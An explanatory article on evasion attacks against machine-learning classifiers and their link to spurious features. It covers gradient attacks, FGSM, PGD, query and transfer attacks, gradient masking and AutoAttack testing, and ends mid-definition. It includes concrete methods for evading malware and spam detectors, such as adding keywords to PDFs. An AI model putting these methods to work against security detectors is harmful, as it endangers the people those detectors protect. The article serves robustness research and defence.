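# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers and their relation to spurious features

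## What an evasion attack is, and what makes a feature spurious

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. A machine-learning classifier learns its rule from labelled examples. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Spammers did this early on by misspelling words that counted against a message and adding words typical of ordinary mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces research on these attacks to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam message past the simple filters of the time while keeping it readable. About a decade later, researchers found that neural networks for recognising images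 fail in the same way, often after changes too faint for a person to see.

Classifiers can also fail without an attacker. Photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier trained on them can learn to rely on the colour of the ground and label a cow on a beach as a camel. The colour of the ground is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation can fail in other pictures.

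A classifier seems to rely on the wrong information both when an evasion attack fools it and when it uses a spurious feature. Some researchers therefore treat the two weaknesses as one, while others object. Much of the disagreement is about what "wrong" means here, so the terms need careful definitions.

### Scores, loss and gradients

The simplest two-class classifier computes one number from the input, called a score, and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a spam filter adds 2 points for the word "prize", subtracts 1.5 for the word "meeting", and blocks anything above 1. A message with "prize" scores 2, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting", the score falls to 0.5 and the message gets through. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers in general as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, where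 the sign of the total gives the class. A deep neural network computes its own features through many layers, but its last step is usually a weighted sum of the same kind. With more than two classes, the classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

Training sets the model's parameters, which are the weights and all the other adjustable numbers. A formula called the loss gives each labelled example a penalty, which is large when the scores favour a wrong class and small when they clearly favour the right one. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all the examples. At each step it computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

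The average loss does not distinguish between right answers reached for good reasons and those reached for bad ones. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, so training tends to give it weight. The average also hides rare failures. To study this, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of images called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A rule that used only the background would get all 56 wrong, but these errors would barely raise the average loss.

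An attacker can use the same gradient method to raise the loss by changing the input while the parameters stay fixed. Lecture notes from MIT contrast this with training, which changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples. In an attack, the gradient has one entry per pixel, which shows whether to brighten or darken that pixel.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on the training data

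*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks first by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for instance by adding doctored examples to the data. In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves the training data and parameters unchanged and alters only the inputs to the trained model. Backdoor poisoning needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, often with a label of the attacker's choice, and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

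A backdoor pattern is in effect a spurious feature that someone created deliberately. An evasion attacker can't create one and has to find a weakness already in the model, whether it came from the data, the training procedure or a quirk of that particular model, so evasion attacks can reveal something about what a classifier relies on.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes

An evasion attack can be untargeted, where the attacker accepts any wrong answer, or targeted, where the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Biggio and Roli call these error-generic and error-specific, because older security research used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or sample. When there are only two classes, as in malware detection, the two kinds are the same.

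Attackers vary in how much they know about the classifier. In the "white-box" case, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and its parameters. Few real attackers have this much access, and researchers study this case mainly to learn how bad an attack could be. In the "gray-box" case, the attacker has partial knowledge and might know the design but not the parameters. In the "black-box" case, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include scores or just the final label. An attacker without access to the parameters can also train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and alter an input to fool it. The altered input often fools the original model too, which is known as transfer.

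Biggio and Roli point out that even the last kind of attacker always knows something about the classifier. Someone attacking a malware detector has to know roughly what kind of features it uses, because padding a program with code that never runs won't fool a detector based on how the program behaves.

What the attacker may change matters most for the comparison with spurious features. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five situations:

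- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker again receives an input and may change it visibly, provided its content survives. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or reframe the picture, since viewers will put up with that.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may supply anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person, such as a voicemail that also triggers a voice assistant.
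- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may supply anything that carries a required payload. Malware, for example, has to go on doing its harm.
- **Unconstrained input.** Anything goes.

*SoK* (2024), a study of what attackers know, reports that academic work has concentrated on the first two situations and has only more recently moved on to the third and fourth. Gilmer and colleagues object that the tight limits in much of this work match no real security problem. They use "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The narrower, more common sense is more useful here. It covers only inputs altered within set limits so that the classifier's answer changes while the true class does not. The boxing pirate carries out an evasion attack, but the cropped video would exceed any tight limit on pixel changes.

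### Measuring a change: the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets

For images, researchers usually state the limit as a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make. They measure the size of a change with a norm, and which of two changes is larger can depend on which of the two common norms they use.

In a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255, one attacker might raise every pixel by 3 and another might raise only one pixel, by 6. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so it is 3 for the first attacker and 6 for the second. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. It is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6 for the first attacker and √36 = 6 for the second. An ℓ2 budget of 6 therefore allows both changes, but an ℓ∞ budget of 3 allows only the first.

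Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can alter every pixel slightly without using more of the budget than altering one pixel would. Under an ℓ2 budget, each altered pixel uses some of the total. Budget sizes also cannot be compared directly across norms or image sizes. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, and changing each by 3 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 3 but an ℓ2 length of about 1,164.

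An attack can have further limits. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and Biggio and Roli describe attacks that keep part of an image fixed, such as the background, so that only the object changes. They also caution that an adversarial example need not be the smallest possible change. Someone trying to get past a detector has good reason to make the largest change allowed, to maximize the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. For program files and text, pixel-style distances mean little, and changes must instead preserve function or meaning.

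### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. This is broader than the everyday meaning, in which a feature is something like fur or a beak. A formula that measures how furry an image is counts as a feature, and so does a sum over thousands of pixels that no person would notice. A feature is useful if its value is correlated with the true label.

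A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label on average, even when an attacker sees each input and makes the permitted change that most weakens the feature's agreement with the label. If the attacker can remove or reverse the correlation, the feature is useful but non-robust. The formal definition quantifies both the original correlation and how much of it remains under attack.

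Whether a feature is robust depends by definition on which changes the attacker is permitted to make, so a different ε, norm or kind of attacker can make a robust feature non-robust, or the reverse. The definition also doesn't require the feature to have anything to do with what the label means.

### Core and spurious features

A core feature determines the true label, even when the data come from a different source. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. For a simple model, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, define spurious features precisely as those that carry no further information about the label once the core features are known. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the bird is the core feature and the background is spurious, because a duck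 pasted onto a forest background is still a waterbird.

In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list several ways such a correlation can arise: skewed selection of the data, groups of very unequal size, and chance in a small sample. They add that a model will favour the spurious feature if it is the easier one to learn.

Outside constructed datasets, people have to decide which features determine the label. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to appear with the object. For example, fingers are spurious for the class "band aid". Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers whether each feature was on the main object, on a separate object or in the background, and took the majority answer. This works for features people can point to in an image, but they note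 that it may miss signals such as gender or race.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that described spurious correlations in causal terms. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80), or is not one a human would use (53). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

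A feature can be spurious by one of these criteria but not by another. In Bell and Wang's example, tidal range correlates with how bright the night is because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is reliable and useful for prediction. Core and spurious features also may not separate cleanly in real data, which *Complexity Matters* (2024), a study of how networks learn the two, acknowledges as a limitation of its artificial dataset.

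### How the two distinctions cross

A feature can be non-robust, spurious, both or neither, because robustness depends on what the attacker may change and spuriousness depends on what determines the label.

| | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | A bird's shape, under a tiny pixel budget | A fine detail of the animal, such as faint bars on its feathers, under the same budget |
| **Spurious** | A water background, under a tiny pixel budget | An incidental byte pattern in a program file, which the attacker can edit cheaply |

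A hypothetical calculation shows why, in the image examples, an attacker can reverse the feather pattern but barely change the water background. Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is 3 brightness levels and water backgrounds are on average 60 levels bluer than land. The attacker can shift that average by at most 3 levels, so the background still predicts the label almost as well as before. If the pale bars on a feather are only 2 levels brighter than the gaps between them, the attacker can reverse the pattern by darkening the bars by 3 levels and brightening the gaps by 3, which leaves the bars 4 levels darker than the gaps.

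Reversing the bars does not change the true class, even though they help to determine the species. The bird in front of the camera is the same bird, and the attacker has altered only one of its core features. Others, such as its shape, are intact and can still identify it.

A classifier can fail to measure a robust background cue robustly, because robustness is a property of a function of the input, not of the thing in the picture. For example, the average blueness of the lower half of an image is hard to change with a small perturbation. A network's internal measure of "water" is a different function, which may agree with average blueness on every ordinary photograph and still change greatly under a small, well-chosen perturbation.

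Whether an attacker can change the background depends on the rules of the attack. An attacker who may replace it can swap the pond for a forest, which reverses the correlation between background and label while the bird remains a waterbird. If the rules protect only the content, the attacker may alter any spurious feature, since none of them determines the label, and is limited only by resources and tools. If the rules allow only tiny pixel changes, the attacker may be unable to change a visible spurious feature.

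Researchers disagree about how far spurious correlations explain adversarial examples. Ye and colleagues name heavy reliance on spurious correlations as a major cause of both adversarial examples and failures on new data. Moayeri and colleagues call the claim that adversarial vulnerability is rooted in spurious correlations "incomplete". Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features that predict the label well on new data from the same source. Such features pass the most common test in Bell and Wang's survey, which is whether a feature holds on new data, at least while the source stays the same. They fail the test of whether a human would use them, so whether they count as spurious depends on the definition. An attack might also work without a spurious feature, by reversing a faint core feature or by using a blind spot of one trained model that matches no pattern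 in the data.

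## How an attacker computes an input that evades a classifier

An attacker only needs to find which permitted changes to an input move the classifier's score furthest. This can be done without knowing whether the classifier relies on a spurious feature, a faint core feature or a quirk of its own. For many classifiers, the gradient shows these changes directly. For others, the attacker can estimate the gradient, or compute it on a different model and hope that the resulting changes also work on the target.

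### Lowering the score within a distance limit

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, treat evasion as an optimisation problem. They consider a detector that computes a score g(x) for each input x and blocks the input unless the score is below zero. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for a new input x that solves:

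minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures how much the attacker has changed the input, and d_max corresponds to the budget ε. The right choice of d depends on the application; in spam filtering it might count altered words, because a heavily altered message no longer gets the spammer's point across. The attacker pushes the score as low as the limit allows, because the defender could catch an input that scores just under zero by moving the threshold slightly.

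The algorithm is gradient descent on the input:

1. Start at x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current point and scale it to length 1.
3. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point lies outside the distance limit or breaks some other rule, project it back onto the boundary of the permitted region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops falling by more than a tiny amount.

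When the features are whole numbers, such as word counts, a small step in an arbitrary direction may not correspond to any real file. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) handle this in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* by changing one feature at a time. They pick the feature with the largest gradient entry among those the attacker can alter, and skip it if the change would raise the score.

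### The linear case, and why dimension matters

A linear classifier's score is the weighted sum g(x) = w·x + b, with weights w and constant b. Its gradient is w for every input x, so the attacker can change the input in the same direction throughout the attack.

Take w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = 0. The input x = (1, 0.2, 0.6) scores 1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the attacker has to remove that 0.9 to reach the boundary. The cheapest way depends on the norm:

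- Under an ℓ2 limit, the best direction is straight against w. The score falls by the length of w, √5.25 ≈ 2.29, for each unit moved, so the smallest change has length 0.9 / 2.29 ≈ 0.39. It is roughly (−0.17, +0.34, −0.09).
- Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker moves every coordinate by the same amount, each against the sign of its weight. The score falls by the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5, per unit, so the smallest change is 0.9 / 3.5 ≈ 0.26 in each coordinate, or (−0.26, +0.26, −0.26).
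- If the attacker pays for the total of all the changes (the ℓ1 norm, or Manhattan distance), it is cheapest to spend everything on the largest weight and raise the second coordinate by 0.45.

Each change brings the input exactly to the boundary, and a hair more takes it across.

These changes are large relative to an input with three coordinates, but they can be small when the input has thousands. A colour image 32 pixels on a side has 3,072 values. Suppose each has a weight of size 0.01 and the attacker may shift each value by ε = 8/255 of the brightness range, about 0.031. Shifting one value moves the score by only 0.0003. Shifting every value in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, enough to flip the classification of an input that scored 0.9.

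*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that an attacker can move the score by εmn when the n weights have average size m. This shift grows with the number of coordinates, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel, so a classifier can hold up well against noise and still be easy to evade. In the example above, choosing the signs at random would typically move the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attacker's 0.96.

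### Kernel classifiers and the density term

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In its kernel version, it scores an input by comparing it with stored examples:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Each xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, αᵢ is a weight that training sets (zero for examples well clear of the boundary), and k measures similarity. A common choice, the RBF kernel, is k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and fades towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. The gradient is then:

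∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

A step against this gradient moves the input away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. Far from all the stored examples, though, every exponential is close to 0, and so is the gradient. If γ is 0.5 and the nearest stored example is 5 units away, its exponential is about 0.000004, so the gradient gives the attacker almost no guidance. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient layer by layer using the chain rule of calculus.

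Descent on the score alone can also end in the wrong place. Training constrains the score only where there are training examples. In empty regions the score can take almost any value, since mistakes there cost nothing during training. A path that leads away from the malicious examples may stop in an empty region where the score is flat and still positive, and the detector goes on blocking the file. The problem is worse for an attacker who works from a surrogate model, because a surrogate is a poor guide to the target where neither has seen data. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective:

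F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate and estimates how densely such samples lie around x. The parameter h sets how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Minimising F moves the input towards regions with many legitimate samples, where the score is more reliable and tends to be negative. The algorithm changes only in step 2, which uses the gradient of F instead of the gradient of g.

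The extra term makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. It can also steer the search away from empty regions where evasion would have worked, which matters most when the distance limit is tight.

### Digits and PDF malware

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to separate 3s from 7s, then altered a correctly classified 3. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255. They changed the image by 10 levels at each step and by at most 5,000 in total, an average of about 6 per pixel. Without the density term, the classifier mislabelled the altered image even though it looked only faintly like a 7, because making it unlike a 3 was enough. With the density term, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked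 like a blend of the two digits.

The test on malware is more realistic because the attacker has to keep a harmful file working. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and split them five times into halves for training and testing. Each detector counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding objects is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless files, then measured the share of malicious files that got through.

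An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector could nearly always get a file past the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Because distance here is the total number of additions, the attack followed the third case of the linear example. It raised the keyword count with the most favourable weight to its cap, then moved to the count with the next most favourable weight. It usually started with "/Linearized", a keyword that appears mainly in legitimate files and is easy to add to any other file.

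The attack succeeded more gradually against the SVM with an RBF kernel. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but mainly because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so descent stopped after a few steps. Adding the density term let the descent continue and considerably raised the attack's success against them. The term also helped against the RBF SVM with γ = 1 under perfect knowledge, but it made the attack on the linear SVM less efficient.

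In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model. Biggio's group trained surrogates on 100 samples, a fifth of the size of the real training set, and labelled them by querying the target. Without the density term, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than it did with perfect knowledge. The attacker still knew a fair amount, since surrogate and target shared both the algorithm and the features, but the result shows that keeping the exact parameters secret gave little protection.

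### Earlier spam attacks and the discovery in deep networks

The attacks on spam filters in 2004 and 2005 had already targeted linear classifiers. Spammers want to alter few words, so it makes sense to start with those that have the largest weights. For some years it was unclear whether non-linear classifiers were safer. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a PDF detector with an RBF kernel, and that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files through. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the kernel's complicated transformation was hard to invert. The gradient attack, which they both co-authored, made inversion unnecessary.

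Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) describe a similar method in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign the image x + r to a chosen wrong class. Finding the exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong class, and adjusted the weight until the network gave that class. On MNIST, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, average distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two small networks on their training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

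According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to visualise what networks learn, and expected that the smallest changes able to alter a classification would affect the background or the structure of the object. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. If the search had produced new backgrounds, evasion and reliance on visible spurious features would have looked like one problem from the start.

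### The sign method and projected gradient descent

Szegedy's procedure was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the true label. The formula applies the ℓ∞ case of the linear example to the loss. For small changes to the input, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. If no pixel may change by more than ε, that sum is largest when every pixel changes by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.

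For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated it on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. The classifier's error in telling MNIST 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. That is a large budget, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly.

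Later measurements count against that last claim. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so if the argument were right, an image and its adversarial version should usually share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The formula εmn therefore holds for linear models but is only a rough guide for deep networks, where the gradient at the starting image can become inaccurate before the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

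Recomputing the gradient along the way deals with this. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Π is the projection that brings the result back within the budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each pixel separately. If a pixel starts at brightness 100 with ε = 8 and α = 2, four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the sign of its gradient entry then flips, the next step takes the pixel down to 106. The one-step method cannot make this kind of correction. For a targeted attack, the attacker steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for the chosen wrong class. Apart from the sign and the choice of objective, the iterative method is the descend-and-project loop of the 2013 attack, and Biggio and Roli count it as an independent rediscovery.

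PGD can still stop at a local peak of the loss, so attackers usually repeat it from random starting points within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the end points were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from one another. A single image thus has many different adversarial versions with similar losses. Mądry's group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from networks on which PGD works smoothly, but PGD can fail badly on others.

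In a classroom-scale experiment, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026, *Evasion Attacks*) trained a small network on MNIST and ran both attacks at the same ℓ∞ budgets, with 20 steps of size 0.01 for PGD. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack, which shows what the extra steps gain.

| Budget ε (0-to-1 scale) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign method | 98.63% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
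| PGD | 98.63% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

The two attacks have almost the same effect at very small budgets, and both make the classifier nearly useless at ε = 0.30. In between, testing with only the one-step attack would overstate the network's robustness, since accuracy under that attack is nearly twice as high as under PGD at ε = 0.15 and more than four times as high at ε = 0.20. Even PGD is somewhat weak here at the largest budget, because 20 steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.20. Biggio and Roli recommend reporting a full curve of accuracy against budget, because a classifier that does better than another at one budget can do worse at a different one.

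### Attacks without the model's gradients

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradient can compute the evading input against a surrogate model and submit it to the target. This step needs no trial queries, though the attacker may query the target to label the surrogate's training data, as with the 100 samples in the PDF experiment.

Adversarial examples computed on one model, the surrogate, fool other models at widely varying rates. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one small MNIST network fooled a smaller one in 20.3% of cases, while examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one in only 6.6%. Larger random noise fooled neither. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) reported success rates of 65% to 72% between RBF SVMs trained on separate sets of digits, using an attack that continued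 past the surrogate's decision boundary. One proposed reason for transfer is that models learn the same predictive patterns from similar data. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists ways to make transfer more likely, including randomly varying the input during the attack and using several surrogates at once.

An attacker who can see the target's scores can also use them to search for an input that evades it. In the usual form of the problem, which *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sets out, the attacker has a perturbation budget and a query budget, and tries to lower the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. Estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time takes two queries per value, one with the value nudged up and one with it nudged down, so a single gradient for a 3,072-value image would take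 6,144 queries. Attackers use fewer queries by nudging many pixels at once in random directions and averaging the resulting slope estimates.

Some attacks do not use the gradient. The Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the margin falls, and otherwise tries another square. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens of queries to find an adversarial example.

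If the target returns only a label, most queries give the attacker no information, because small changes usually leave the label the same. The attacker therefore works near the boundary between classes, where a small change can alter the label. A typical attack starts from an input that the target already puts in the wrong class and does a binary search along the line towards the original. Ten queries narrow the crossing point to about a thousandth of the distance. The attacker then tests small random changes to see which side of the boundary each falls on, estimates which way the boundary faces, moves to a better point, and searches again closer to the original. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that this takes thousands of queries. Hiding the scores therefore increases the number of queries an attacker needs but doesn't prevent the attack.

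*RobustBlack* (2024) notes that query attacks generally succeed more often than pure transfer attacks, and describes hybrids that use surrogates to choose promising changes and queries to correct them. But the ranking depends on the setting. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports tests on 100 images inside a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in steps. Following a surrogate's gradient fooled the target in 29% of runs. Estimating the target's own gradient with eight queries per step fooled it in only 10%, because each step of the generator moved the picture back towards its original class. Using eight queries per step to alter the condition that guides the generator fooled it in 49%.

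### Why a failed attack proves little

A failed attack shows only that a particular method with particular settings did not find an input that evades the classifier. For example, Han and Rubinstein trained RBF SVMs on all ten MNIST digits and attacked them with gradient descent limited to 30 steps. The attack succeeded on about 92% of test images with γ = 0.05 and about 24% with γ = 0.5. Ordinary accuracy was also higher at γ = 0.5, so a designer might have concluded that the larger value improved security without reducing accuracy.

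Gradient descent can fail against a classifier that is still easy to evade. With a large γ, the kernel fades quickly and leaves flat regions between the classes, where descent stalls. Descent on the leading class's score can also lower the runner-up's score, so that the runner-up never overtakes it. Han and Rubinstein instead tried descending the ratio of the top score to the second-highest, and success against the γ = 0.5 models rose from about 24% to 100%. The gain was smaller on a second set of digits, where success rose from 38.2% to 71.2%. Against another type of model, the new attack did slightly worse than ordinary descent, so it is sensible to test a classifier with several different attacks.

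A defence can flatten or scramble the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, study defences whose design makes it unavoidable, and give a way round each of three mechanisms:

- A defence may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels. The attacker runs the full classifier forwards, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged.
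- A defence may transform the input at random. One gradient then reflects one random draw, so the attacker averages over many.
- A defence may run a long correction loop on the input first, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker rewrites the search so that it covers only inputs that the loop would leave alone, and no longer has to differentiate through it.

Athalye's group applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the original papers' budgets. Six of the seven kept at most 9% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. Adversarial training with PGD, which trains the model on perturbed inputs, was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of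 small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

Hummel and colleagues rounded the attacked images to 16 brightness levels, and accuracy at ε = 0.15 recovered from 32.47% to 46.56%. They present this only as an illustration, which is right because they computed the attack against the network without rounding. The gain shows how much rounding weakens such an attack, but not what an attacker who knew about the rounding could do.

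Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the model beats one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these signs should appear if the gradient attack is working properly. Researchers then began to treat their absence as proof of real robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that defences that inject random noise into the network can mask gradients without showing these signs. Athalye's group had already warned that the list might not cover every case.

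### How researchers test robustness in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack, originally meant accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses how sensitive this measure is to the attack's settings. A weak attack can only overstate a model's robustness, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for the perturbation budget used. When a model that relies on spurious features is compared with one that doesn't, a weak attack will make one seem more robust if it has flatter gradients.

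The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It needs no tuning by the user, and many models that had looked robust did much worse under it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for this kind of robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise adopts it as the standard. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) sets out, it combines four attacks:

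- An untargeted PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
- A targeted version of the same attack with a loss built from ratios of score differences. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so a model can't weaken the gradient just by being overconfident.
- A targeted form of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends random restarts for it, since a wider search helps most against models trained for robustness.
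- The Square Attack, which uses only scores and so still works when the gradient is useless.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The mixture addresses several of the failures described above, but a fixed set of attacks can't be tailored to every new defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* also cites a 2019 checklist in which Nicholas Carlini and others ask evaluators to design adaptive attacks for the defence at hand, use a varied set of attacks, and check that each has run long enough to converge. AutoAttack meets much of the second and third requirements, but evaluators still have to design adaptive attacks themselves, especially for defences that use randomness or steps without gradients.

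Testing under a single norm can also mislead. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing system, found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the robustness reported under a single norm and the worst-case robustness across several norms. The system also screens models for masked gradients before it runs the compute-intensive attacks. It combines three signals, including the discrepancy between attacks with and without access to the model.

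## Predictive patterns that small perturbations can reverse

A gradient attack finds a small change to an input that greatly changes a classifier's score, but finding such changes does not explain why they exist. Before 2019, many researchers regarded this vulnerability as a defect. Some attributed it to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where almost any boundary between classes may pass close to most inputs. Others attributed it to overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training examples. On both accounts, the directions in which an attacker changes an input do not help distinguish cats from dogs.

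Ilyas and colleagues proposed that image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but are too faint for people to notice. According to the theory, ordinary training picks up these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can then reverse them with a small change to the image. The main evidence comes from several experiments on altered training data. The theory also includes a set of definitions and a simple model that can be solved exactly.

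### The formal definitions

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature f on an input x. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature so that its average is 0 and the average of its square is 1, since otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. Writing E for the average over the data, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if:

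E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

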